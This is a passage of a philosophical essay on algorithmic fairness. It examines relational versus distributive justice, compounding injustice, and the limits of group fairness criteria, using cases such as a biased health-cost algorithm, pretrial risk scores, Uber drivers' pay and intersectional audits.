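Martha Minow's *dilemma of difference* is that institutions can make a stigmatised difference worse either by ignoring it or by paying attention to it. If a school gives a deaf child no help, she cannot follow the lesson, but if it sends her to a separate class, it marks her as different. Minow proposes questioning the norm that makes the child different. The teacher could teach the whole class to sign, which would make deafness matter less in that room. Designers of decision systems face the dilemma when they choose whether to use group membership as an input. Following Minow's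 advice, they would ask whose abilities and circumstances the job or service itself assumes.

### The distributive view in formal fairness criteria

Formal fairness criteria look distributive in Young's sense. Each one compares how favourable decisions, errors, or the chance of an outcome at a given score are distributed across people or groups. The philosopher Youjin Kong makes a related criticism of criteria that combine race and gender.

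The link is easiest to see through equality of opportunity. The textbook *Fairness and Machine Learning*, by Solon Barocas, Moritz Hardt and Arvind Narayanan, distinguishes three conceptions of it, and each roughly corresponds to one of the criteria.

| Conception | What it requires | Nearest criterion |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Narrow | People with similar qualifications now have similar chances | Individual fairness or, for groups, sufficiency |
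| Middle | Decision-makers discount differences in qualifications that come from past injustice | Separation, loosely |
| Broad | Society gives people of similar talent and ambition similar prospects in life | Statistical parity |

Sufficiency suits the narrow view because it lets a decision-maker treat equal scores as equal qualifications. Statistical parity suits the broad view if we assume that talent and ambition are spread evenly across groups, because groups would then succeed at similar rates in a society that gave everyone a fair start.

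Separation only partly fits the middle view. A decision-maker who has to equalise error rates may need to gather better data on a group that the tool predicts badly, and so bears part of the burden of that group's history. But separation takes the outcome Y as given. If poor schools have left fewer members of a group able to do a job, a perfectly accurate test satisfies separation without making any allowance for their schooling.

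The broad view loses the most when it is expressed as statistical parity. It concerns schools, families and housing over a whole lifetime, whereas statistical parity measures the results of one decision. A firm could reach parity by lowering the pass mark for one group without changing anything that held the group back.

The criteria also define a group only by a shared attribute. In the formulas, a and b can stand for any two values in a column of data, such as left-handed and right-handed. The philosopher George Sher argued against giving special attention to race or sex because people fall into as many groups as there are combinations of people. Young replies that a social group is a set of relations and not merely a shared attribute. Its members have a common history and identity, often because others have treated them as one kind of person. Young's account, unlike the formulas, gives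 a reason to check error rates by race before checking them by handedness.

Someone can use a formal criterion without holding a distributive theory of justice. An auditor can measure error rates because a gap may be a sign of subordination, and Young agrees that oppression often causes distributive injustice. The criterion's distributive origins become a problem when a firm or a court treats meeting it as proof that people are being treated as equals.

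### Status and power as goods to distribute

A defender of distributive equality can try to account for the whole relational view, including its objections to domination and low status, by treating power and status as goods that people must have in equal amounts.

Equal shares of opportunity or power are not enough, however, for people to relate as equals. If a court lets no defendant see or challenge a risk score, all defendants have the same opportunity to challenge it, which is none. If two colleagues take turns controlling each other's pay for a month, without having to answer to anyone, they have equal power over the year, but at any given time one of them is subject to the other's unchecked control.

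The distributive theorist can redefine the good as freedom from anyone's unaccountable power and require that everybody have it in full. That gives the right verdict on the court and the colleagues, so the two theories need not disagree about cases. But to define the good this way, the theorist must first describe the relation between the people. Young's point about static things still holds in this form. A judge's power over a defendant consists partly of the clerks who file the order, the deputies who carry it out and the higher court that might reverse it, so nobody could hand it over like a sum of money.

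The disagreement is therefore smaller than Young's language suggests, and is partly about which description comes first. It still affects practice, because an auditor concerned with how goods are distributed will ask for a table of outcomes by group, while one concerned with relations between people will ask who can overrule whom.

### When a hierarchy of office is acceptable

A plausible theory of relational equality cannot condemn every judge, teacher and manager. The philosopher Niko Kolodny has tried to identify which hierarchies are objectionable. On his account, one person has higher social standing than another by having greater power, greater authority (others generally do as that person says) or greater consideration, which is the regard people attract for traits such as race or wealth.

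Alexandratos (2025), in *Anthropologies of Social Life and The Critique of Relations of Inferiority*, lists the main conditions under which Kolodny considers such an asymmetry acceptable. The asymmetry stays within one context, such as a classroom or a flight. The superior helps others pursue ends they have chosen themselves, as a flight attendant serves passengers who chose where to go. Higher-order decisions, such as laws, regulate the superior. The two people can also be equals in other recognised relationships, for example as voters. Racism is unacceptable for a different reason. If a listener rates a white musician above an equally talented Black one, the difference in regard comes from race and not from anything the listener has reason to value in music.

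A nurse who decides which patients a doctor sees first does well on these conditions, but a judge who sets terms of release does worse, because jail affects the defendant's work and family life outside the courtroom and does not serve ends the defendant chose. If Kolodny's conditions are right, the remaining ones matter more for a court, so it needs especially good rules and appeals. Republican theories of domination support a similar requirement, based on the idea of unaccountable power.

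Alexandratos thinks the conditions are necessary but not sufficient. A manager may value constant presence at work and apply that standard equally to men and women. A woman who neglects her family to meet it will earn the same regard as the men, but only by conforming to a standard she had no part in setting. Alexandratos would therefore add that people lower in the hierarchy must be able to change the framework in which others judge them.

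This is too much to require for each individual, since no applicant can rewrite an aptitude test before taking it. It is more reasonable to require it for groups, since a firm could let a union or a panel of past applicants challenge what the test measures.

### Whether equal relations can be unjust

The philosopher Andreas Bengtson argues in *Unjust Equal Relations* that whether equal relations can be unjust depends on the version of relational egalitarianism, the theory that justice requires equal relations. Most relational egalitarians say that moral equals should relate as equals, which leaves open how moral unequals should relate. Suppose moral status depends on the capacity for rational agency, so that a parent and a two-year-old are moral unequals. If moral unequals ought to relate as social unequals, it is unjust for the toddler to have an equal say over bedtime.

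One can accept the verdict on bedtime without accepting that explanation. Giving a toddler equal authority is bad for the toddler, and a parent has a duty to protect the child's interests. Bengtson considers the objection that equality still counts in favour of giving the child a say, but the child's interests limit how much say the parent should give.

Versions of relational equality that take account of responsibility matter more for decisions about adults. Bengtson imagines two people, Prudent and Lazy, and argues that it may be unjust for them to relate as equals if standing should reflect how responsibly people have acted. By the same reasoning, some people have a claim to more political power than others, contrary to "one person, one vote".

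Accepting this would bring back much of what Anderson objected to in luck egalitarianism. Officials would have to judge how responsibly each person had lived, and would be distributing standing as well as money. Anderson can allow that conduct affects what people receive, since democratic equality lets access to income depend on work and permits just punishment. But Anderson grounds equal standing in every competent adult's capacity for moral responsibility, not in how well they have used it. On that view, a defendant with a long record of missed court dates may get stricter conditions of release, but has the same claim as anyone else to a hearing and an answer.

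## Accurate predictions of unjustly produced differences

A risk tool may give one group higher scores than another because police record that group's offences more fully, or because hierarchy has left the group poorer, sicker or more exposed to crime. In *Big Data and Compounding Injustice*, Hellman (2020) distinguishes injustice that makes data inaccurate from injustice that accurate data record. Better data will correct inaccurate records but, according to the abstract of the published article, will not reduce unfairness that accurate records reflect.

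### How hierarchy gets into a prediction

To build a predictive tool, designers choose an outcome, find records that measure it, and pick features that correlate with it. Hierarchy can affect each step.

The choice of outcome matters because institutions often want to know something that no database contains. For instance, a hospital wants to find the patients who most need help, but a vendor sells it a forecast of their bills. Even if the forecast is right about every bill, a hospital that relies on it can select the wrong patients.

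Measurement is biased when records miss more of the outcome in one group than in another. Courts want to predict crime but mostly have data on arrests. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2024) cites research from Seattle, where concentrating police in certain areas led to higher arrest rates for Black people who delivered drugs than for white people who did the same.

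Arrest data can also be biased in the other direction. Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues (2021) found in *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense* that police generally arrest a larger share of white offenders than of Black offenders for assault and robbery. They consider the possibility that police may put less effort into solving the least serious violent crimes when the victims are Black. They are cautious about causes because the link between race and arrest in their regressions changed direction depending on which crimes they included. Correcting arrest data might therefore narrow a racial gap in predicted drug offences and widen one in predicted robberies.

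Features can contain errors too. *Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities* reports that medical records understate the family history of Black patients, so a score that ignored race underestimated their risk.

Even an accurate feature can mislead if the outcome a model predicts is only a proxy for the one that matters. Suppose two people each have three past arrests, but one is from a heavily policed neighbourhood and the other is from a lightly policed one. People tend to be arrested after fewer offences where there are more police, so the person from the heavily policed area has probably offended less. If neighbourhood has little effect on offending, that person is also less likely to offend again. But a model that predicts arrests will rate that person as the higher risk, because they are more likely to be arrested again.

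Zanger-Tishler and colleagues turn this into a test for leaving a feature out. Let Y be the true outcome, Y′ the recorded proxy, X the features already in the model and Z the feature in question. If the model's forecast is linear in Z, then omitting Z improves predictions of Y whenever

E[Cov(Y, Z | X)] and E[Cov(Y′, Z | X)] have opposite signs.

In the example, Z is heavy policing, which is associated with more future arrests and less future crime among people with the same arrest record. A designer can calculate Z's covariance with arrests from the data, but usually has to make an assumption about its covariance with crime. Adding more columns to a dataset therefore can't substitute for measuring the right outcome.

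Even if designers avoided all these errors, a gap might remain because the groups live in different conditions. Arrest data alone cannot show whether this is the cause of a gap. For example, two towns might each have 1,000 people in group A and 1,000 in group B. In one town the police treat the groups unequally, while in the other the groups live in unequal conditions.

| | Group A | Group B |
| --- | --- | --- |
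| Town with unequal policing: people who offend | 300 | 300 |
| Town with unequal policing: share of offenders arrested | 50% | 25% |
| Town with unequal conditions: people who offend | 300 | 150 |
| Town with unequal conditions: share of offenders arrested | 50% | 50% |
| Arrests in either town | 150 | 75 |

The two towns have identical arrest records. Complete records of offending would show no gap in the town with unequal policing, but would still show one in the other town. A researcher needs evidence from outside the arrest files, such as a survey of victims, to tell the towns apart. Real cities probably have both problems.

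Fairness criteria that compare error rates can overlook a real difference that injustice has produced. Matt Kusner and Joshua Loftus give an example in a 2020 article that Stoyanovich and Wood reprint in *Introduction and Algorithmic Fairness (Part 2)*. A lender can satisfy one such criterion by approving the same share of disabled and non-disabled people among applicants who would repay a loan. But if employers refuse to hire disabled people, fewer of them will be able to repay, and the criterion ignores everyone who cannot.

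### Health costs as a stand-in for need

In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied a commercial algorithm that a large academic hospital used to choose patients for a programme offering dedicated nurses and additional appointments. The sample was 6,079 Black patients and 43,539 white patients from 2013 to 2015. The algorithm used one year's insurance claims, but not race, to predict each patient's medical costs in the next year. The hospital automatically put forward patients who scored above the 97th percentile and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th.

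The cost predictions were about equally good for both groups. Among patients with the top 5 percent of scores, Black patients went on to cost $35,541 on average and white patients $34,059. The scores thus nearly satisfied sufficiency for cost but fell far short of it for health. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and white patients 3.8.

The disparity arises because Black patients cost about $1,801 less per year than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Everyone in the sample had insurance, but Obermeyer and colleagues point to other barriers, such as transport, work and child care, doctors' perceptions of Black patients, and those patients' lower trust in the health system. In a simulation, they replaced healthier white patients above the cutoff with sicker Black patients below it until Black and white patients at the cutoff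 were equally ill. This raised the Black share of the patients the hospital automatically put forward from 17.7 to 46.5 percent.

They also trained new algorithms on the same data, changing only the outcome being predicted. Black patients made up 14.1 percent of the highest-risk group when the algorithm predicted total costs, and 26.7 percent when it predicted active chronic conditions. Doctors corrected little of the original algorithm's bias. Of the patients who joined the programme, 19.2 percent were Black, compared with 18.3 percent in a simulation that picked patients at random within each band of scores.

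The manufacturer repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. Working with the researchers, it tested an algorithm that predicted a combination of health and cost, which cut the excess by 84 percent, to 7,758. This was an experiment, but they planned to build the improvement into later versions. According to Scientific American's *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm*, eight top health insurers, two major hospitals and the Society of Actuaries declined to comment.

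Zanger-Tishler and colleagues later used a synthetic version of the hospital's data to look for a remedy when designers can predict only costs. They compared a model that used all the available information with one that used only current health, without past spending or demographics. The smaller model identified more high-need patients at every programme size, and it also selected more Black patients.

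The hospital's cost records accurately showed a real difference in spending, but the mistake was to treat low spending as a sign of good health. Correcting that mistake reveals a real difference in illness, with Black patients in the sample having an average of 1.90 active illnesses and white patients 1.20. Accurately predicting illness helps the disadvantaged group in this case because a hospital responds to a high score by offering help, whereas a court may respond to a high score by sending someone to jail.

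### A perfect risk score

Green imagines a pretrial tool that never makes a mistake about who would reoffend. Green argues that it would still label more Black defendants as high-risk, because the gap in base rates would remain.

In the first section's example, 500 of the 1,000 people in group A and 250 of the 1,000 in group B reoffend. A perfect tool flags exactly those people and, because it makes no errors, satisfies both separation and sufficiency. If the court jails everyone the tool flags, it jails 50 percent of group A and 25 percent of group B.

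The imperfect tool in that example also flagged 500 people in A and 250 in B. Making it perfect would free 200 people in A and 100 in B who would not reoffend, and would jail 200 others in A and 100 in B whom the old tool had missed. Green accepts that greater accuracy would help some low-risk Black defendants whom a judge might otherwise stereotype. But the difference between the groups' detention rates would stay the same.

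Green's argument can be set out in five premises:

1. A perfect score satisfies separation and sufficiency.
2. The disadvantaged group really does reoffend at a higher rate, so a court that follows the score will detain more of its members.
3. Oppression produced that difference.
4. Detaining more of the group's members deepens the group's disadvantage.
5. A decision system that deepens a disadvantage that oppression produced is, to that extent, unjust.

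A system can therefore meet both criteria and still be unjust. This doesn't imply that the criteria are useless or that a less accurate tool would be better.

The claim about what a perfect score satisfies is true by definition. The thought experiment is about whether greater accuracy would solve the problem, so it works even though nobody can build a tool that produces perfect scores.

The argument depends on the empirical claim about reoffending. If unequal policing explained the whole gap in arrests, a tool that predicted actual crime would detain both groups at the same rate. Green says the gap is larger than differences in arrest and enforcement can explain. Fogliato and colleagues' findings on assault and robbery make it harder to attribute the gap to over-arrest for those offences, but also show that arrest rates are a poor guide to the gap's size.

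Green attributes the difference to oppression and rejects the idea that some groups are inherently more criminal. That explanation is plausible for the United States as a whole, but it doesn't show how much of the gap in a particular county comes from injustice.

The claim that detention deepens the group's disadvantage is less certain. Detention harms defendants' court cases and job prospects, but it can also prevent crimes against members of the same group. Whether the group ends up worse off depends on how these effects compare, which the thought experiment does not specify.

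The last premise is a moral one. Hellman and the legal scholar Benjamin Eidelson both accept something like it, but for different reasons.

### Compounding injustice

Hellman holds that if an action would compound a prior injustice, that is a reason against doing it. The principle applies whether the actor uses the earlier wrong itself or only its immediate effects as a reason to make the victim worse off.

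In Hellman's clearest case, a life insurer charges Amy more because her partner has abused her, which makes her more likely to die in the coming year. The higher price accurately reflects her risk, but the insurer is using the abuse against her and adding a financial cost to it. In another case, an employer rejects Aliyah because she lacks skills, after she went to a school that the state had unjustly underfunded. The employer doesn't care why she lacks them, but Hellman still thinks the employer bears some responsibility because it chose its hiring criteria knowing that schools were unequal.

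Machine learning may make it harder to avoid compounding injustice. Hellman imagines a lender that stops using income because racial discrimination has lowered the pay of applicants like Darnell. Its new model uses credit history, health and marital status instead. But discrimination at work may also have damaged Darnell's credit, his health and his chances of marrying, so the lender could compound the same injustice through different variables.

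The principle gives a reason not to compound injustice, but other reasons can outweigh it. Hellman thinks it is strong enough that the insurer should not charge Amy more, and suggests requiring this by law so that insurers who do the right thing don't lose customers to those who don't. Hellman concedes that for employers and lenders, it may matter only when an applicant falls just short. A court could therefore be justified overall in detaining a dangerous defendant, even if doing so compounds an injustice.

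Hellman also considers Brett, who grew up in a family where crime was common and whose father and brother are in prison. If it seems wrong to count this against him at a parole hearing, there may be a reason to avoid compounding misfortune as well as injustice. Hellman leaves this open, but accepting it would tie the principle less closely to past wrongs, and the principle would start to look like a general concern for people who are already badly off.

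### Patterned inequality

Eidelson (2021), in *Patterned Inequality, Compounding Injustice, and Algorithmic Prediction*, locates the problem in a decision's future effects. An inequality is *patterned* when members of a socially salient group, such as a race or gender, are disproportionately among the worse off. Eidelson argues that such a pattern does harm that an equally large but unpatterned inequality would not.

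Part of the harm comes from self-confirming stereotypes. If race correlates with skill, employers will use race to guess at skill. Black workers who expect this have less reason to invest in training, which strengthens the correlation. Segregation adds to the harm because people get jobs and information through their neighbours and friends, so one person's bad luck affects the others. Stigma also makes the public less sympathetic. Eidelson contrasts the punitive response to crack cocaine in Black communities with the response to opioids in white ones. These effects make people less likely to relate to each other as equals, so patterned inequality is a relational harm as well as a distributive one.

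An accurate algorithm that hands out opportunities by predicted merit will tend to preserve unjustly produced differences. Real predictions, being imperfect, make this worse. People from a disadvantaged group who would do very well often have less in common with past high performers, so they look like riskier choices. As a result, fewer of them appear among the predicted best candidates than among the actual best.

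Eidelson's objection doesn't depend on oppression having caused the difference. If the same pattern had arisen innocently, the case for changing it would be just as strong. The objection also doesn't depend on a wrong to the individual whom an employer or court turns down. Eidelson disagrees with Hellman mainly on these two points, and their views lead to different results in some cases.

| Case | Compounds injustice? | Sustains patterned inequality? |
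| --- | --- | --- |
| An employer rejects Aliyah for skills her underfunded school did not teach | Yes | Yes, if she belongs to a disadvantaged group |
| A state denies parole to a white man whose violence stems from childhood abuse | Yes | Not noticeably |
| A prison hires only tall guards, which excludes most women | No, because nobody wronged women by making them shorter | Yes |

Eidelson also argues directly against Hellman's principle. Suppose a state uses a personality test to predict violence, and a prisoner does badly on it because of childhood abuse. The state would use the same test in a world without abuse, so it isn't exploiting the abuse. Eidelson thinks the state owes this prisoner what it owes anyone who is equally badly off, equally responsible for their situation and equally dangerous. If using someone's past abuse directly seems worse, that may be because it suggests the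 insurer or the state finds the abuse acceptable. Hellman replied that their intuitions may differ.

Eidelson's account seems better for judging a whole decision system. Many useful predictors, such as criminal history, would predict reoffending even in a just society. It is hard to say how far a court that relies on them is implicated in earlier wrongs, but the court can still ask how its policy will affect the existing pattern of inequality. Unlike Hellman's account, however, Eidelson's leaves out the objection a defendant might reasonably have to being jailed because of what others did to him, even if his detention has no measurable effect on racial inequality.

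### The earnings of Uber drivers

On either account, fully explaining a disparity does not show that it is just. A 2018 study by Cook, Diamond and colleagues is a useful test case. It found that among more than a million Uber drivers in the United States, men earned about 7 percent more per hour than women, although Uber's pay formula did not use gender.

The study traced the gap to three differences. Men had more experience driving for Uber, worked in more profitable places, and drove faster, which let them fit in more trips. *Spatial, Social and Data Gaps in On-Demand Mobility Services* (2023) notes that these explanations do not involve discrimination by customers. It lists being close to home and safety concerns among the reasons for drivers' choices.

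In *Fairness and Machine Learning*, Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan reject the conclusion that no discrimination occurred. Showing that the platform and its passengers treated men and women alike does not explain why men and women differ in experience, location and speed, and discrimination elsewhere could be part of the reason. For example, a woman might avoid a profitable area at night because she fears assault, which would look like a preference about where to work in the data.

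The company's choices may also affect how much each difference changes drivers' pay. *Uncovering Disparities in Rideshare Drivers Earning and Work Patterns* (2025) describes how gig platforms control information about demand and their own rules, so workers have to piece it together from online forums and each other. Experience probably pays more when a company withholds this information, and sharing it could narrow the pay gap. Still, the original study is useful because it suggests that policing passengers' behaviour would do little to raise women's pay.

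### The case for accurate prediction

Ignoring real differences in risk can hurt the people it is supposed to help. Eidelson describes a bank whose accurate criteria lead to very few loans for Black applicants. If the bank relaxes the criteria and many of the new borrowers default, foreclosure or bankruptcy could leave them worse off than if they had never borrowed, and could also deepen the racial pattern. In that situation Eidelson would favour the original criteria, despite the larger disparity in lending.

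A similar argument applies to crime. If police already neglect some violence against Black victims, as Fogliato and colleagues suggest, a court that played down the risk of such violence could add to the neglect. Anyone who objects to jailing people for risks that injustice created also has to consider the other people who live with those risks.

The best-known evidence for accurate prediction in bail decisions is *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* by Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018). They trained an algorithm on arrests in New York City and simulated what would have happened if judges had followed its ranking of defendants. Because nobody can observe what jailed defendants would have done if released, they used differences between judges. Lenient and strict judges saw similar defendants, so the researchers could start with the people lenient judges had released and work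 out which of them the algorithm would have jailed.

In the simulation, judges could have jailed up to 41.9 percent fewer people with no increase in crime, or reduced crime by up to 24.7 percent without jailing more people. "Crime" here mainly meant failing to appear in court, the risk judges were supposed to consider under New York law. These gains could be made while also reducing racial disparities in jailing. They were possible because judges were releasing many high-risk defendants while jailing others who posed little risk.

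The simulation doesn't refute Green, because it compares an imperfect score with real judges, while Green compares a perfect score with a just society. A tool can reduce both jailing and racial disparity and still leave a gap that injustice produced. But someone who rejects the tool because of that gap should explain why the existing gap, which may be larger, is preferable, or offer a better alternative. Green objects to treating release and jail as the only options.

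The simulated gains also may not appear in practice. Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Experimental evaluation of algorithm-assisted human decision-making*, analysed preliminary data from a randomised trial of the Public Safety Assessment, in which a judge saw the scores in some cases but not in others. Seeing the scores had little overall effect on the judge's decisions or on racial differences in those decisions. The New York simulation assumed that courts would follow the algorithm, but this trial suggests that a judge who is free to ignore a score may decide much as they would without it.

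## What group fairness criteria cannot register

Separation, sufficiency and statistical parity cannot show whether a gap between two groups results from a hierarchy, which auditors usually want to know when they find one. Each criterion is an equality between groups, so it stays the same if the groups are swapped, even when one group ranks above the other. The criteria can also miss harm that affects everyone equally, because they only compare groups with each other.

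### Exchanging the groups

The imperfect risk tool in the first section flagged half of group A and a quarter of group B. Suppose A is a group that others have long treated as inferior. Now imagine a second county where the dominant group gets A's results and the subordinate group gets B's.

| | First county: subordinate group | First county: dominant group | Second county: subordinate group | Second county: dominant group | Gap in either county |
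| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flagged as high-risk | 50% | 25% | 25% | 50% | 25 points |
| False positive rate | 40% | 13.3% | 13.3% | 40% | 26.7 points |
| False negative rate | 40% | 40% | 40% | 40% | 0 |
| Positive predictive value | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% | 0 |

Statistical parity and separation fail by the same amounts in both counties. In the first county, the extra false alarms fall on people whom others already suspect because of their group, and help confirm that suspicion, whereas the group affected in the second county has no such reputation. Everyone who is wrongly flagged has a complaint, but the errors reinforce a ranking of groups only in the first county.

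Some fairness measures do show the direction of a disparity. Brzezinski, Stachowiak and colleagues (2024), in *Properties of fairness measures in the context of varying class imbalance*, write six common criteria as the protected group's rate minus the other group's, so the sign shows which group has the higher rate. *Properties of Group Fairness Metrics for Rankings* (2022) treats showing which group is at a disadvantage as a basic requirement for a metric. But the sign only shows which group did worse in this set of decisions, and in the second county that is the dominant group. Information about the hierarchy has to come from somewhere else. The software toolkit *AI Fairness 360* (2018), for example, defines a privileged group as one that has historically had a systematic advantage, which a confusion matrix cannot show.

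*Bounding and Approximating Intersectional Fairness through Marginal Fairness* (2022) calls it reasonable for a measure of unfairness between two groups to be symmetric. Singh (2026), in *Detecting and Mitigating Bias by Treating Fairness as a Symmetry Operation*, defines fairness by a related kind of symmetry, calling a classifier fair if switching a person's sensitive attribute, with their merits held fixed, leaves its output unchanged. Singh accepts that this definition ignores any effect the attribute has through other features. Much of the disadvantage discussed in the previous section enters predictions that way.

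A symmetrical rule has the advantage of protecting everybody, and an agency can apply it without first ruling on who is oppressed, which matters when the people it answers to disagree about that. The argument from exchanging the groups shows only that passing or failing such a rule is not a test of subordination, not that the rule is bad.

### Race and sex as social positions

The formulas also assume that each person has a group label that means the same thing in every context. Hanna, Denton and colleagues (2019), in *Towards a Critical Race Methodology in Algorithmic Fairness*, object that this treats race as an attribute of individuals, when it is better understood as a relation that institutions have built between groups. They argue that group criteria make races mathematically comparable by leaving out the hierarchy among them.

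Group fairness criteria also depend on racial labels that can be recorded inconsistently. The Broward County records behind the COMPAS dispute used six racial categories, but Jeff Larson of ProPublica told Hanna and colleagues that he did not know how the county had assigned defendants to them. Police may rely on what a person says, on state records or on an officer's impression, and one person's recorded race can differ between files in the same jurisdiction. An error rate "for Black defendants" therefore depends partly on who classified them. Hanna and colleagues suggest choosing a measure of race that fits the purpose. For racial profiling, the relevant measure is the race an officer perceives, while the race people select on a form may be suitable for studying rates of illness.

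Social position can also affect a person's racial label. Hanna and colleagues cite research suggesting that Americans who lose a job or go to prison may become more likely to place themselves in a darker racial category. If that is right, some of the outcomes an auditor compares across races have also affected who is counted in each race. The effect would have to be very large to explain a gap like the one ProPublica found, but it is hard to reconcile with treating race as a fixed input.

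They do not recommend dropping race from the data, since racism continues whether or not anyone records it. They favour reporting results separately for each group as a description, and studying the practices that produced the data. Some problems with the data are clear without comparing error rates. One survey they cite, for example, found that predictive policing systems in nine of 13 jurisdictions used data from periods when the police were under investigation for corrupt, biased or otherwise illegal practices.

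Counterfactual fairness looks more promising than the group criteria, because it uses a model of how race or sex affects everything else about a person. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020), in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, argue that causal models of this kind misunderstand what sex is. They start with graduate admissions at Berkeley in the 1970s, when the university accepted 44 percent of male applicants and 35 percent of female applicants. Within departments the gap disappeared, because women applied more often to departments that were harder to get into. The computer scientist Judea Pearl represents this with two equations, where S is sex, D is choice of department and A is admission:

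D = f(S)

A = g(S, D)

To find the direct effect of sex (S), an analyst holds the choice of department (D) fixed, say by imagining that everyone applies to mathematics, and then changes S. The calculation assumes *modularity*, meaning that the analyst can alter one causal link without disturbing the others. S must therefore keep its meaning and its other effects when the analyst cuts its link to D.

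Hu and Kohler-Hausmann compare this with treating Catholicism as a cause of Sunday Mass and belief in the Pope's infallibility. Those practices and beliefs are part of what Catholicism is. If all Catholics began attending a Saturday service at a temple, a modular model would imply that Catholicism was otherwise unchanged, which is hard to believe. They argue that steering men towards mathematics and women away from it is likewise part of what makes sex a social status. An analyst who removes that pattern and then measures the effect of "sex" is no longer measuring the effect of that status.

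Their other example is an admissions officer who rejects people with attached earlobes because a childhood bully had them. This is irrational and may well be wrong, but it implies nothing about anyone's place in society. If people with attached earlobes faced different expectations about their careers, the same rejection would resemble sex discrimination.

This criticism is most convincing against counterfactuals that change a whole society, such as one in which men and women apply to mathematics in equal numbers, and weaker against those that change one person. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann criticise the usual interpretation of experiments that send employers matching CVs under different names, but such an experiment can still show how employers respond to the names, which requires no change to society. Counterfactual fairness also concerns one person at a time.

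Even so, whoever builds the model has to decide which of a woman's traits would have been different if she had been a man. Her career plans and choice of department might have been. If those traits are part of what it is to live as a woman, the data cannot show which would have changed. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann propose diagrams of what makes up a social category instead of what it causes, but concede that people would still need a moral theory to say which ways of acting on the category are wrong.

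### Smaller groups

*Intersectionality*, a term coined by the legal scholar Kimberlé Crenshaw, refers to the way that systems of subordination such as racism and patriarchy combine. Black women can face treatment that neither Black men nor white women face. Fairness researchers have mostly responded by applying the same criteria to smaller groups, and this does catch something. As Wang, Ramaswamy and Russakovsky (2022) point out, a classifier can be fair by race and fair by gender but unfair where the two meet. In a hypothetical firm with 100 applicants in each subgroup:

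| | Women hired | Men hired | Rate for the race |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Black applicants | 10 | 30 | 20% |
| White applicants | 30 | 10 | 20% |
| Rate for the gender | 20% | 20% | |

An audit by race or by gender finds no disparity, while an audit by subgroup finds that only 10 percent of Black women and 10 percent of white men get a job. If the subgroups are the same size, these two rates must be equal for the totals by race and gender to balance. The subgroup audit gives the two shortfalls equal weight, so it has the same symmetry as the audits by race and gender.

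Youjin Kong calls the dominant approach "parity and attributes". In an example from the Blog of the APA's *Unfairness in AI* (2022), a company divides applicants by race, gender and disability into eight subgroups and hires 30 percent of each. Kong denies that this is enough for fairness, and in *Are "Intersectionally Fair" AI Algorithms Really Fair to Women of Color?* (2022) distinguishes this weak sense of intersectional fairness from a stronger one. For instance, the company could hire from every subgroup at the same rate and still give everyone from one subgroup its worst jobs.

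*Factoring the Matrix of Domination* (Ovalle, Subramonian et al., 2023) reviews 30 papers on AI fairness that cite the literature on intersectionality. The papers overwhelmingly reduced intersectionality to improving metrics for demographic subgroups. When they mentioned power, they mostly meant power within the process of building AI, such as control over the choice of data. The sample came from one search phrase, so it may not represent the whole field. Ovalle and colleagues criticize researchers for stopping at subgroup metrics, but they do not reject the metrics, which the hiring table shows can be useful.

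Subgroup audits also become less reliable as more attributes are combined, because the subgroups get smaller. In *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness*, Himmelreich, Lum and colleagues (2024) count 2,592 subgroups from three two-valued attributes, one three-valued attribute, nine ethnic backgrounds and 12 nationalities or localities. Many would contain too few people for a meaningful error rate; in a group of one, the model's accuracy can only be 0 or 100 percent.

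### A hiring game

Comparing groups has another limit, which would remain even if every group were large and everyone agreed about who was subordinate. *It's Not Fairness, and It's Not Fair* (Fish and Stark, 2022) shows this limit with a simple model of a firm and a job candidate, drawing on Anderson's account of relational equality.

The firm needs a worker and the candidate needs a job, and each starts with a payoff of −1 to represent that need. The firm offers a wage w between 0 and 3. If the candidate accepts, the firm gets 2 − w and the candidate gets w − 1. These payoffs always add up to 1, the surplus from the match. A wage of 1 only offsets the candidate's need for work, leaving a payoff of 0, and a wage of 1.5 splits the surplus evenly.

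If the candidate refuses, both turn to the rest of the market. The candidate finds work at an outside wage, o(x), and gets o(x) − 1. The firm fills the job at a cost of o(f) and gets 2 − o(f). Neither knows these figures in advance, so both have to act on their beliefs about them.

In a *Nash equilibrium*, everyone has correct beliefs about what the others do and does as well as they can given those beliefs. Fish and Stark use a weaker concept from the economists Drew Fudenberg and David Levine, the *self-confirming equilibrium*. People still do the best they can given their beliefs, but those beliefs only have to be right about events that actually occur and can be wrong about what would have happened otherwise.

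Suppose two candidates, Mira and Joan, are equally productive. Mira and the firm both believe Mira could earn 1.1 elsewhere, and Joan and the firm both believe Joan could earn 1.9. The firm thinks filling either job through the market would cost it 1.9. In fact, either woman could earn 1.5 elsewhere, and a replacement would cost the firm 1.5.

| | Mira | Joan |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Surplus from hiring her | 1 | 1 |
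| Outside wage that she and the firm expect | 1.1 | 1.9 |
| Wage the firm offers and she accepts | 1.1 | 1.9 |
| Her payoff | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| The firm's payoff | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| What she would really get by refusing | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The firm offers Mira 1.1 because it expects her to refuse anything lower and sees no reason to pay more. She accepts because she expects no better elsewhere. Her acceptance ends the game before the market makes an offer, so neither of them learns that she could have had 1.5. Only a refusal would reveal the mistake, but because of that mistake she sees no point in refusing. Joan's belief is equally wrong, but she benefits from it.

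If everyone in one group were in Mira's position and everyone in another were in Joan's, some of the formal criteria would detect the difference. An audit of hiring would find no violation, because everybody gets a job. An audit of wages would find violations of statistical parity and separation, because equally productive people earn different amounts depending on their group. Sufficiency would still hold, since any given wage goes with the same productivity in both groups. Fish and Stark need a different example to show all the criteria failing together.

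### Treating everyone equally badly

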